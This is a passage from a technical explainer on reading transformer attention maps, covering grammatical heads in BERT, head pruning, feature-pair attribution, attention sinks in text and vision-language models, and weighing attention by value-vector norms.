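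| Relation | Best head's accuracy | Fixed-distance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

A head's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. A head that finds 70% of noun modifiers does no better than always attending to the next word. Position cannot explain the results for determiners and direct objects, since the best fixed distance is right only about half the time or less. No single head was good at grammar in general. One head correctly linked a mention to an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time, compared with 52% for matching the main words and 69% for a simple set of rules.

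These figures measure where the largest weight falls, not how large it is, so a peak of 0.2 on the right noun counts as much as one of 0.99. The test also ignores BERT's separator and start tokens, although Clark and colleagues report that this made little difference for most heads. The results describe only one model, from 2018, and later work by Luger and colleagues concludes that a head's behavior across varied text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. For example, a head can put its largest weight on the right noun for 94% of determiners and do something else whenever the current word is not a determiner.

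### Kinds of token

A head can also match on the token type of the query, the key, or both. Correia and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of their translation model that attended from question words to the question mark at the end of the sentence. When the query was a question word, the question mark received 98.5% of the weight on average. In their example of a statement that contained "what" but no question mark, the last token did not get a high weight, so the match needed both the question word and the question mark.

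Such a peak is as sharp as the one in the worked row, and it plausibly helps the model, because "what" often needs a different translation in a question. But every question produces nearly the same row, so the peak can't show what is important about a particular question.

One head may match on several unrelated things. Luger and colleagues examined an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier research had linked to measuring line width. For that task, the head attends from one line break to a previous one. On varied text, it also attended from the second piece of a long word to the first ("ability" to "interpret") and from the last three digits of a year to its first digit ("776" to "1"). Two of these three behaviours put the peak on a neighbouring token, but the head is not positional, because it requires particular tokens at both the query and key positions.

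A high score can even result from a mismatch. In a later head of the same model, the token for a country often attended to whatever did not belong to that country. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. They had first noticed that "Knicks" attended to "Kidd" while "Nets" did not, although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. Someone who saw only the row for "Knicks" would probably take it for a link between a team and its player.

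### Sharp heads and important heads

The best evidence that sharpness correlates with importance comes from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* by Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019). They trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, and studied the 48 heads of the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. They measured each head's confidence by averaging the largest weight in each row over many rows, leaving out the end-of-sentence symbol. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate how relevant each head was to the output. This method starts with the output score of the model's top prediction and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each input contributed.

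Head confidence and relevance agreed reasonably well. Positional heads were mostly among the most confident and the most relevant, and all of them had confidence above 0.8 in all three language pairs. If a head in such a model is usually very sharp, that alone makes it a fair guess that the head matters to the translation.

The evidence for that guess has some weaknesses. The comparison is a pair of plots for one English-Russian model trained on film subtitles, with no correlation coefficient. Relevance propagation is an estimate from a single run of the model, not an experiment. Voita and colleagues also normalised the results within each layer, so they rank a head only against others in the same layer.

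One clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer. In every trained model, this head was far more relevant than the others in its layer and pointed to rare words, yet its confidence was low. In the subtitle models, when a sentence contained at least one word outside the 500 most common, the head's peak fell on the rarest token in 66% of cases and on one of the two rarest in 83%. Rare words often carry much of a sentence's meaning, so a reader who looked only for near-one-hot rows would have missed the head whose peaks best tracked semantic importance.

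A larger problem is that the agreement is about heads, while people who read attention maps usually want to know about tokens. In a previous-token head, each word attends sharply to the word before it, so nearly every word in the sentence receives one peak. In "She visited Aunt Sally", "She", "visited" and "Aunt" would each receive one. The head may be very important to the model, but its peaks cannot rank the words by importance, because nearly all of them receive the same attention.

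Voita and colleagues then removed heads. They gave each head a gate that could block its output, added a penalty for every open gate, and continued training the encoder with the rest of the model fixed. With 38 of the 48 encoder heads removed, the English-Russian model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The full model scored about 29.6. A model trained on subtitles lost 0.25 points with only four heads left. Heads with a recognisable function were removed last, which supports the relevance estimates.

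The experiment shows that the model could learn to do without about four in five of its encoder heads, so a peak in an arbitrary head is weak evidence that the translation depends on it. The 38 heads may still have contributed to the original model, because the encoder kept training as they were removed and some of the remaining heads took on new functions. Positional heads, for example, began to track grammatical relations as well. These are small translation models from 2019, so the agreement and the proportion of removable heads may not carry over to current language models.

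### Comparing texts and swapping tokens

To find out what a head matches on, a researcher can start by collecting its attention rows over many varied texts and looking at the sharpest ones. Simple statistics help to find candidate heads. Luger and colleagues, for instance, score every head by its average weight on the token pairs that an exact induction head would link. This score works for literal copying but misses heads that match on rhyme or meaning.

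Luger and colleagues also check whether a head's queries, keys and outputs fall into separate clusters. These vectors formed separate clusters for the head that handled years, long words and line breaks. They formed one continuous cloud for a head that helps select the answer to multiple-choice questions, and the researchers remain unsure whether that head has one behaviour or many. They treat clusters as a source of hypotheses, because differences that stand out in such a plot may have no effect on the scores.

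In the worked row, the peak on "Aunt" has at least two possible explanations. The head may attend to the previous position, or it may match first names with the titles that come before them. The next step is to make three small changes to the text that would distinguish these explanations.

| New text | If the head matches on position | If the head matches names with titles |
|---|---|---|
| "She visited old Sally" | Peak on "old" | No peak on "old" |
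| "She visited Aunt dear Sally" | Peak on "dear" | Peak still on "Aunt" |
| "She visited Aunt today" | "today" attends to "Aunt" | "today" gives "Aunt" much less weight |

Each change can alter more than the intended property. The second text, for example, is odd English, and an unusual input may affect the vectors at every position. Testing several versions of each change is therefore safer than testing one.

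Swaps can also expose unexpected limits. The examples Luger and colleagues had seen suggested that their head would link the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. When they substituted successive years into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

### Attributing a score to pairs of features

The most detailed method available breaks the score itself into parts. Kamath and colleagues first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector in the residual stream as a sum of a few directions out of a very large set. These directions are known as features, and researchers label them by looking at the texts in which they are active. If feature *a* has the direction $u_a$ and is active at position *i* with the strength $f_a(i)$, the attention score becomes

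$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{a}\sum_{b} f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\;u_a^\top W_{QK}\,u_b \;+\; \text{terms for biases and error}$$

Each term is the contribution of a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the source position. The researcher sorts the terms by size and reads the labels of the features in the largest ones.

Using this method on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found a more complicated mechanism than the textbook induction head. The high scores on "Sally" came partly from features for any name and partly from features for the names of aunts and uncles, so a single dark cell in an attention plot can have several causes that add up. They then removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys of the heads involved, between 3% and 10% of all heads, and left the rest of the computation unchanged. The model stopped answering "Sally" and instead predicted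 generic names for aunts. When the prompt contained "Aunt Mary Sue", the match between "Mary" and the token after "Mary" contributed independently of the match between one aunt-or-uncle name and another.

The earlier step, in which "Sally" attends back to "Aunt", matches the worked row. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attention scores for this step came mostly from features at "Sally" that represent first names and features at "Aunt" that represent a title before a name. This favours the second explanation in the table above, but not decisively, because Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position for later work.

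They acknowledge a more basic limitation. The method explains a score, while the attention weight depends on how that score compares with all the others. Because the score is a sum, a researcher can apply the same breakdown to A and to the runner-up and subtract. With invented numbers that add up to the scores of the worked row, the result might look like this:

| Query feature and key feature | "Aunt" (A) | "Sally" (B) | Difference |
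|---|---|---|---|
| First name, title before a name | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Constant part of the query, anything to do with names | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All other terms | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention score | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The second line adds 2 points to A's score but nothing to its margin over B. That margin of 6 comes almost entirely from the match between a first name and a title. A list of the largest terms in A's score alone would have included both lines.

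Attribution can also show that two peaks on the same word have opposite causes. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found one set of heads that attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and wrote information that the statement was plausible. Another set attended from the colour to "banana" when the two didn't fit, and wrote information that the statement was discordant. When the researchers replaced the "yellow" feature with "red" in the queries of these heads, attention moved from the first set to the second, and the answer changed to "No".

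In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space shared by an attention head's queries and keys into a few low-dimensional, interpretable parts, such as one representing a word's category. The attention score is high when a query and key align within one of these parts.

Luger and colleagues needed both attribution and swaps to explain one especially misleading peak. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head that responds to mismatched places gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The word "a" itself could not account for this weight. Attribution showed that the largest term paired an Ivory Coast feature at the query with a Zambian feature at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital,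 lowered it to 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so the mismatch clearly raised the weight, but for most mismatched countries the weight was far below 0.87.

The Zambian features at the word "a" came from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity and the only earlier token connected with Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and written the features at "a", where the later head's keys read them.

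## Checking whether the peak falls on an attention sink

If a head keeps nearly all its weight on the first position of the text, or on a punctuation mark, even when the other words change, that position is an attention sink.

Suppose the worked row comes from the text "Visit Aunt Sally", with the query at "Sally", in a left-to-right model that places a start-of-text token before every text. A is that token, B is "Sally", C is "Aunt" and D is "Visit". The first position can attend only to itself, so at any given layer the vector at A is the same for every text. A therefore gets 99.6% of the weight even though its vector contains no information about Aunt Sally.

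### Attending to nothing

A head cannot give every position zero weight, because the weights in a row must sum to 1. Many heads respond to something specific that is missing from most texts. When it is missing, a head that spread its weight over the words would add a blend of their value vectors to the residual stream. If the head instead puts the weight on a position whose projected value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing, which researchers call a no-op.

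Separating A from the rest of the sum shows how the no-op works:

$$o_i = \alpha_{iA}\,\tilde v_A + (1-\alpha_{iA})\sum_{j \neq A}\beta_{ij}\,\tilde v_j$$

Here $\beta_{ij}$ is the weight that position *j* would have if A were not in the row. For B, C and D these weights are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and the factor in front of them is 0.0037. If A's projected value vector is near zero, the head's output is the mixture of the three words given by these weights, scaled down to 0.4%. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes this factor as an implicit gate that each head computes for its own output.

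A's score of 8 then works as a threshold. If the text contained a word that the head responds to, and its key scored 14, that word would get 99.8% of the weight and the head would switch on. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) reproduces two examples of such switching from earlier work. A head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start of the text. A head in Llama 2-7B has varied attention patterns on computer code but attends almost entirely to the first position on Wikipedia text.

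### From separators to key biases

Clark and colleagues described the pattern in BERT before it was called an attention sink. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the model's attention went to the separator, a token that marks the end of a segment of text. The separators put more than 90% of their own attention on themselves and each other, which left little weight for collecting a summary of their segments that other positions could read.

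Clark and colleagues also calculated how sensitive BERT's training loss was to each attention weight. From about layer 5, where attention to the separators becomes heavy, the loss gradients for those weights become very small, so slightly more or less weight on a separator would hardly change the output. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. The researchers took this as a sign that heads attend to separators when their usual function doesn't apply.

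Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023, in work on running models over very long streams of text. To save memory, a model can discard the stored keys and values of old tokens. According to Ran-Milo's summary, discarding the sink's keys and values caused a catastrophic loss of performance, while keeping them allowed stable generation far beyond the training length.

This result and the BERT result can both hold in the worked row, although they seem to conflict. A small change in A's weight matters little if A's value is near zero. Deleting A makes the softmax divide all the weight among B, C and D, so the head writes their values at about 270 times the previous strength. Deleting the start-of-text token can therefore ruin the prediction, even though the token has no semantic importance and may contribute almost nothing.

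*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) summarises later work by Gu and colleagues, who found that sinks appear during training and that their location depends on the training objective and the data. The sinks behave like a bias in the keys, a fixed extra score that absorbs weight without representing any content. When Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, no sinks emerged in models of up to a billion parameters.

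### Why softmax requires a sink for some tasks

Those experiments don't show whether a softmax model could have managed without a sink if training had gone differently. Ran-Milo proves that it could not for one kind of task. Each sequence in this task begins with a start token and contains one trigger token at a random position. Every token except the start token carries random numbers. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the token vectors so far, except the start token's. At every other position, it must output zeros. The task is a simplified version of what the apostrophe head does.

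For a model with one attention layer, the theorem says that as the largest error on any input approaches zero, the weight on the start token approaches 1 at every position except the trigger. (The proof allows exceptions with a probability that can be made as small as one likes.) The head needs the values of ordinary tokens when it reaches the trigger, so it cannot set them to zero. Everywhere else it has to avoid writing them. The proof turns this into a contradiction:

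1. Suppose a nearly perfect model leaves a noticeable share of the weight on an ordinary token at a position where the output should be zero.
2. The values of several tokens might cancel out. But the model must also output zeros on shorter sequences, where there is nothing for a token's value to cancel against. The value of that ordinary token must therefore be nearly zero by itself.
3. The same holds for a whole range of tokens, because the failure in step 1 has a definite probability. Within that range there are two tokens that differ clearly in just one of their numbers.
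4. Place each of the two between a start token and a trigger. The correct averages differ, but neither token can add anything to the output, and nor can the start token. Only the trigger's value remains, multiplied by some weight.
5. The model's two outputs can therefore differ only along the direction of the trigger's value. The two tokens can be chosen so that the correct answers differ in another direction as well, so the model must be wrong about at least one of them.

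The argument assumes that the weights in each row must have a nonzero sum. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and divides the others by the number of positions, so every weight in a row can be zero. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU attention model that solves the task exactly and gives the start token zero weight at every position except the trigger.

Trained models showed the same contrast. On sequences of 16 tokens, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all its weight on the start token at every position except the trigger, and this hardly varied over 1,000 test sequences. A ReLU model reached similar accuracy with almost no weight on the start token. For deeper softmax models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position. In a model with four layers of four heads, at least one head had no sink while others had strong ones.

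The theorem covers a task where the output must be exactly zero and the input includes a token with no content. Heads in a language model probably only need outputs small enough not to disturb later layers. The proof also shows only that a head that must output zero needs a sink. A head that attends to a sink may still have a substantial output, because the sink's value vector may not be small.

### How a model builds a sink

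GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and each of its heads adds a constant bias $b_Q$ to every query. The score therefore includes a term that does not depend on the query's word:

$$\frac{b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

This is a fixed bonus for position *j*. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in the smallest GPT-2, this bonus is far larger for the first position than for any other. The feed-forward part of the first layer gives the first position's vector three very large entries, and the key matrices of later heads give those entries a large effect in the direction of the bias.

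The researchers then changed one component at a time. They used 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long, and measured the deeper layers' average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each passage to the first position.

| Change to GPT-2 | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 0.017 |
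| Swap the processed position signals of the first two positions | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns for the enormous entries | 0.367 |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

Erasing the first word lowered the attention weight on the first position by only 0.002. A dark column under "She" in a GPT-2 attention map is therefore almost entirely due to the word's position at the start of the text.

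Other models lack one or another of these components and still have sinks. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models*, describe a different circuit in models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which has no learned position vectors. It starts from the fact that the first position attends only to itself. Later positions average many value vectors, which partly cancel. If the value vectors have length 1 and each has a cosine *c* with a common direction, the expected squared length of the average is

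$$c^2 + (1-c^2)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2\Big]$$

At the first position the sum is 1, so the length is 1. With *c* = 0.5 and weight spread evenly over ten positions, the length is about 0.57. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at the 65th. The feed-forward parts of the first two layers respond to this difference by adding a very long vector to the first position, in nearly the same direction for every text. After normalisation, almost nothing of the original word remains, so later heads compute nearly the same key for that position in every text.

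When Peng and colleagues removed the start-of-text token from Llama's input, the sink disappeared from the second layer but came back in the third, on whatever word was now first. They also tracked how the sink developed during training from scratch in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward networks. The sink first appeared in deep layers, then spread over several early positions in shallower ones, and finally settled into a circuit in the first two layers.

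Attention sinks also become more common with more training. In one set of models with about a billion parameters and a start token, 36% of heads put an average of more than 0.3 of their weight on the first position after 20 billion training tokens, and 77% did after 100 billion. Without a start token, the share rose from 10% to 80%.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked three models of similar size and found no sink heads in the first two layers at any point in training. It suggests that a no-op is only useful once earlier attention has mixed the tokens. But Peng and colleagues saw a sink in Llama's second layer, so the absence of early sinks is not a general rule. The 2026 paper also found that sinks developed more abruptly with one training corpus than with another, and that a mixture-of-experts model had weaker sinks, so a threshold that suits one model may not suit another.

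### Explanations of what sinks are for

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, sorts the main explanations for sinks into four groups. One is the no-op. Another involves circuits built on outliers, the unusually large activations found at sink positions. A third treats the sink as an implicit bias in the attention calculation, and the fourth treats it as an anchor, a fixed reference point for the geometry of the other tokens' vectors. Researchers have also proposed that sinks keep the tokens' vectors from becoming too similar as successive layers mix them.

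Many of these explanations are compatible. Outlier circuits and key biases concern how a model produces a sink, and the no-op concerns why training would favour one. A head that attends to a sink also mixes the other tokens less, so the no-op and the limit on mixing may be the same behaviour, with the first describing a single head and the second the whole network.

The anchor explanation is easier to tell apart from the others because it predicts that a model should perform worse without a reference point. Peng and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one that has gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. After 100 billion training tokens, 86% of heads in the ordinary model were sink heads by the 0.3 threshold, compared with only 2% in the gated model. Both models averaged about 61.6% on five multiple-choice benchmarks. A model apparently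 has little need for a sink when it can reduce a head's output directly, which favours the no-op explanation. However, the models were small, and gating also limits mixing, so the comparison does not separate the no-op explanation from the mixing one.

### Sinks in images

Vision-language models turn patches of an image into tokens and place them in one sequence with the words of the question. In many of these models, a few patches receive a large share of the attention from the question regardless of what the question is. Researchers nevertheless often read this attention as a record of which parts of the image the model used.

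*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions about small details in large images, where the correct region was known. A patch counted as a sink if it lay outside that region and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if the attention within the image were spread evenly. In seven models, these sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image in the most affected layer.

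The keys of these patches pointed in almost the same direction as the key of the text sink, the text position that drew the most attention from the question. To test whether this direction caused the high attention, the researchers replaced the keys of eight random patches with the text sink's key. In the four models they edited, the eight patches then took 91% to 97% of the attention within the image, compared with at most 9% when given a random key of the same length.

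They then moved the sink patches' keys back to the typical image value along that direction. In the same four models, this raised the text sink's share of the question's attention by 10 to 21 percentage points but left the share of the object in question unchanged. Accuracy changed by at most three points.

The worked row shows why the attention would go there. If B were a patch with the same key as A, it would also score 8, and A and B would get about 50% each. Lowering B's score to 2 would then move nearly all of B's weight to A and almost none to C or D.

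The edit hardly changed the answers, but it did change the attention map. Before the edit, the most-attended patch never lay in the correct region in these four models. Afterwards it did in 16% to 72% of images, because the sinks no longer outranked the patches in that region. Zhang and colleagues also used the maps to choose a part of the image to enlarge. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the object 78% of the time when chosen from the original map and 10% of the time when chosen from the cleaned map.

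### Sinks that carry information

Gemma-4 did not fit this pattern. Most of its layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, so the question's tokens cannot reach the text sink, which lies too far back. A few image patches act as sinks instead, but their values are of ordinary size and dominate the output of those layers. In the largest Gemma-4 model tested, the edit changed the distribution over the first word of the answer by 0.53 nats, compared with a few thousandths of a nat in the four other models, so the model was using what those patches supplied. Zhang and colleagues also cite Luo and colleagues, who treat visual sinks as carriers of meaning.

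For text, Stephen Zhang, Mustafa Khan and Vardan Papyan proposed in 2025 that sinks "catch, tag, release". Several tokens attend to the same sink, which adds the same vector to each, and later heads can use this shared tag to find the group again. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the tags and found that the tags carried usable information, such as whether a statement was true.

A peak on an attention sink can carry information even when the sink is a start-of-text token whose vector never varies. If "Sally" attends to the sink and other words do not, the sink's value marks "Sally" as different from them, provided that the value is not close to zero. The peak may therefore indicate something about the word at the query position, but nothing about the start token.

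A sink later in the text can also hold content, because its vector has taken in information from the tokens before it. Full stops in the DeepSeek model held the content of whole sentences, so not every peak on punctuation can be dismissed.

### Testing a peak

Four tests can help to identify a sink. Each is cheap, and each can mislead.

| Test | Result that suggests a sink | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
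| Run the head on unrelated texts | The peak stays on the same position | The texts may share an opening, and some sinks move |
| Look at the type of token | Start token, separator, punctuation or line break | Punctuation can carry content, and an ordinary first word can be a sink |
| Measure the length of the residual stream vector | Many times longer than at other positions | Some sinks have no such vector, or form before it appears |
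| Measure the projected value vector | Much shorter than at other positions | Some sinks have values of ordinary length |

The most direct test is to compare unrelated texts, because a sink by definition draws attention regardless of content. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) average a head's weight on the first position over all query positions from the seventeenth onward, and count the head as having a sink if the average exceeds 0.3. This excludes the short early rows, where a peak means little, so the row in the worked example would not count as evidence on its own.

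The texts should begin with different words. If they all open with the same instructions, the test cannot distinguish a head that attends to the first position from one that responds to the word "You". Averaging over texts can also hide the cases where a head is active. The apostrophe head would look like a sink head on most texts, but its peak on an apostrophe would still be evidence of a match. Sinks can also form at other positions. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* reports interventions that create them at arbitrary positions.

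The type of token at the peak is best treated as a reason to run the other tests. In translation models, the end-of-sentence symbol is a plausible sink. Voita and colleagues excluded it from their measure of head confidence; a measure that included it could rate a head as confident because the head is usually idle. But the translation head that attended from question words to the question mark also peaked on a closing symbol, and its attention depended on the content of the query. Conversely, many Qwen and OLMo models have no start-of-text token, so the sink column in their attention maps is labeled with an ordinary word.

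A very long residual stream vector often accompanies a sink, but neither requires the other. In Qwen3, Yang and Song found that the extreme activation appeared at layer 6 for all 50 prompts in one comparison, while the sink formed at layer 3 for ten of them and at layer 7 for the other forty. A researcher who relied on vector length would have missed the ten early sinks until layer 6. Peng and colleagues trained models that reserve a few entries of the residual stream for the first position. These models had stronger sinks than the baseline, with much shorter vectors.

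In images, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each property separates sinks from other patches, with 100% meaning perfect separation and 50% meaning chance. Vector length averaged 80% across the seven models with sinks, but fell to 25% in the worst case, where the relationship was reversed. A short value vector averaged 72% and fell to 8%. Similarity to the text sink's key, after subtracting the average image key, never fell below 99%. Comparing keys is therefore probably the better test for a second sink when a model's main sink is known, although the evidence comes from vision-language models. A short value vector is more useful for judging whether a known sink adds anything than for finding one.

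To check the worked row, the researcher would replace "Visit Aunt Sally" with several dozen longer, unrelated texts. If the start-of-text token, A, still gets nearly all the weight from late query positions, the row shows either that this head had nothing to fetch at "Sally" or that it is marking "Sally" for later use. Neither explanation implies that the start-of-text token is important to the meaning.

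### Removing the sink from the map

Many attention maps leave out the sink's column and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, because the other weights would otherwise be too small to see. In the worked row, this gives B 66.5%, C 24.5% and D 9.0%. "Sally" now appears to dominate the head, although its original weight was 0.25%.

The rescaled weights are the $\beta_{ij}$ of the earlier formula, so they show the mixture the head would write if it put no weight on the sink, but they no longer show how much weight the sink takes. If A's score were 2 instead of 8, A would have 40% of the weight and the three words 60%, and the rescaled map would look the same. Printing the total weight outside the sink beside each row, here 0.4%, would make the difference visible.

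An image map that shows each patch's share of the attention within the image has already been rescaled this way. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink received 57% of the question's attention on average over the layers examined, which a map of the patches alone does not show.

Rescaling a map doesn't change the model's output, but removing the sink's key inside the model changes the head's output, as the failures after discarding sink tokens showed. Lowering only a visual sink's score shifts the attention to the remaining text sink.

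### Models with gates or learned sink scores

In some recent models, a head can contribute little or nothing without putting its attention on a sink token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* mentions GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model that adds a learned sink score, and Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention.

A learned sink score *b* enters the softmax as though it belonged to an extra position with no value vector:

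$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_n e^{s_{in}}}$$

The weights on the actual tokens then sum to less than 1. Suppose *b* is 8 and the row contains only B, C and D, with their usual scores. Their weights are 0.25%, 0.09% and 0.03%, and the other 99.6% goes to the learned sink. Plotting software that sets the darkest colour to the largest value in each row would show "Sally" in black. The first token can still attract attention in such a model. Yang and Song strengthened the first-position sink in GPT-OSS's full-attention layers by editing the hidden states of an earlier layer, so the usual tests are still needed.

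With gated attention, the head's output becomes

$$o_i = g_i \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j$$

where $g_i$ is the gate, written here as a single number although a model can have one for each entry of the head's output. A gate of 0.0037 on a row of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% gives the same output as the original worked row with an empty A. The attention map shows no sink, and the head is just as silent.

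Sources disagree about how much gating reduces attention sinks. Peng and colleagues found almost none in their gated models, while *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* offers a theory of how gating can remove the extreme activations while largely preserving the sinks. The kind of gate may explain the difference, so it is worth measuring the sinks in the model being studied.

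Gates also change what a sharp peak on a content word means. In a model with an ordinary sink or a learned sink score, a content word can get 99.6% of the weight only if its score is far above the sink's, so the peak shows that the head isn't using the sink to keep its output small. In a gated head, the word doesn't have to outscore a sink. The head can put 99.6% of its weight on "Aunt" and then multiply the result by 0.01, which can be seen only in the recorded gate values.

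## Weighing the peak by what the value vector adds

How much a peak adds depends on the length and direction of the position's projected value vector, and on what the other heads in the layer add. This is true whether the peak falls on a sink or on a content word.

### Two rows with different lessons

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.80 on "the" and 0.15 on "Zambia". If the projected value vector at "the" has length 0.1 and the one at "Zambia" has length 2, "the" adds a vector of length 0.08 and "Zambia" adds one of length 0.30. Most of the head's output therefore comes from "Zambia", even though the attention map peaks on "the".

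Such a reversal is very unlikely in the worked row. Even if A's vector had length 0.05 and the vectors of B, C and D each had length 1, A would add about 0.05, while B, C and D together would add at most 0.0037, their total weight. A would still supply at least 93% of the head's output.

But the head's whole output has a length of only about 0.05. If another head in the same layer outputs a vector of length 2, the head with the near-one-hot row has little effect on what the layer adds.

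| Row | Position | Weight | Length of vector | Length it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate peak | "the" | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Moderate peak | "Zambia" | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Worked row | A | 0.9963 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Worked row | B, C and D together | 0.0037 | 1 | at most 0.0037 |

As a position's weight approaches 1, its share of the head's output also approaches 1, unless its value vector is zero. This is true of any weighted sum, so a researcher can't learn anything about the token from it. For a near-one-hot row, the useful comparison is therefore between heads. For a moderately peaked row, the researcher also has to compare positions within the head.

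### Vector lengths in BERT

In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length, or norm, of each weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rVert$, instead of the weight alone. They called this norm-based analysis and applied it to BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens from the earlier survey of BERT's attention maps.

Vector lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around the average, which is rarely enough to reverse a clear ranking by weight. The exceptions were the special tokens and punctuation marks that received the most weight. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was -0.69, so separators that received more weight tended to have shorter vectors. The correlation was -0.34 for the token that opens every passage, -0.25 for commas and full stops, and -0.06 for all other tokens.

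Short vectors cancelled much of the large weight on separators, which supports the view that BERT's heads use them for a no-op.

Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. Leaving out special tokens and punctuation changed these figures to 0.69 and 0.28. At equal attention weight, a very common word therefore contributes less in BERT than a rare one, which an attention map doesn't show.

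Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure against word alignments made by people. They trained models to translate German into English, and for each English word they picked the German word with either the largest weight or the longest weighted vector. They scored these pairs with an error rate on which 0 is a perfect match with the human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 with weights and 25.0 with weighted vectors. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. Some of the difference between weights and weighted vectors came from the end-of-sentence token, which often had a large weight and a short vector.

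The choice of layer mattered much more than the choice of measure. Averaged over all layers, the error rates for the two measures were 68.5 and 60.4. The result also depended on pairing each German word with the English word the model had just read. Pairing it instead with the word the model was about to produce raised the best layer's error rate to 41.4, even with weighted vectors. Including vector length improved the alignments, but it did not make the peaks in an arbitrary layer reliable.

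### Different weights with the same output

Value vectors also determine whether another row of weights could have produced the same output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that many other rows could have when the text has sufficiently more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so in a row of 128 positions, some combinations of the value vectors must sum to zero. One can shift weight between the positions in those combinations without changing the head's output.

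A near-one-hot row leaves little room for this ambiguity. Weights can't be negative, and all except A's are already close to zero, so only A's could fall much. The output would then stay the same only if A's value vector were a weighted average of the other positions' vectors. The ambiguity is a more serious problem for rows whose weights are spread across many positions.

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of each row that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. When they did this for the Wikipedia passages, BERT's large peak on separators in the middle layers disappeared. This suggests that these peaks contribute little, and it is more convincing because Kobayashi and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from vector lengths.

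### Adding direction to weight and length

Vector length cannot show whether two contributions reinforce each other or cancel out. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) instead scores a position by the distance between its vector and the output. But as Cunningham and Muça Cirone point out, distance doesn't separate a vector that reinforces the output from one that opposes it. Their own measure, the contribution weight, does:

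$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j)}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\;\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\;\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

A position's contribution weight is the product of its attention weight, the ratio of its value vector's length to the output's length, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is positive if the value vector points partly in the output's direction, negative if it points partly in the opposite direction, and zero if the two are at right angles. The contribution weights of all positions sum to 1.

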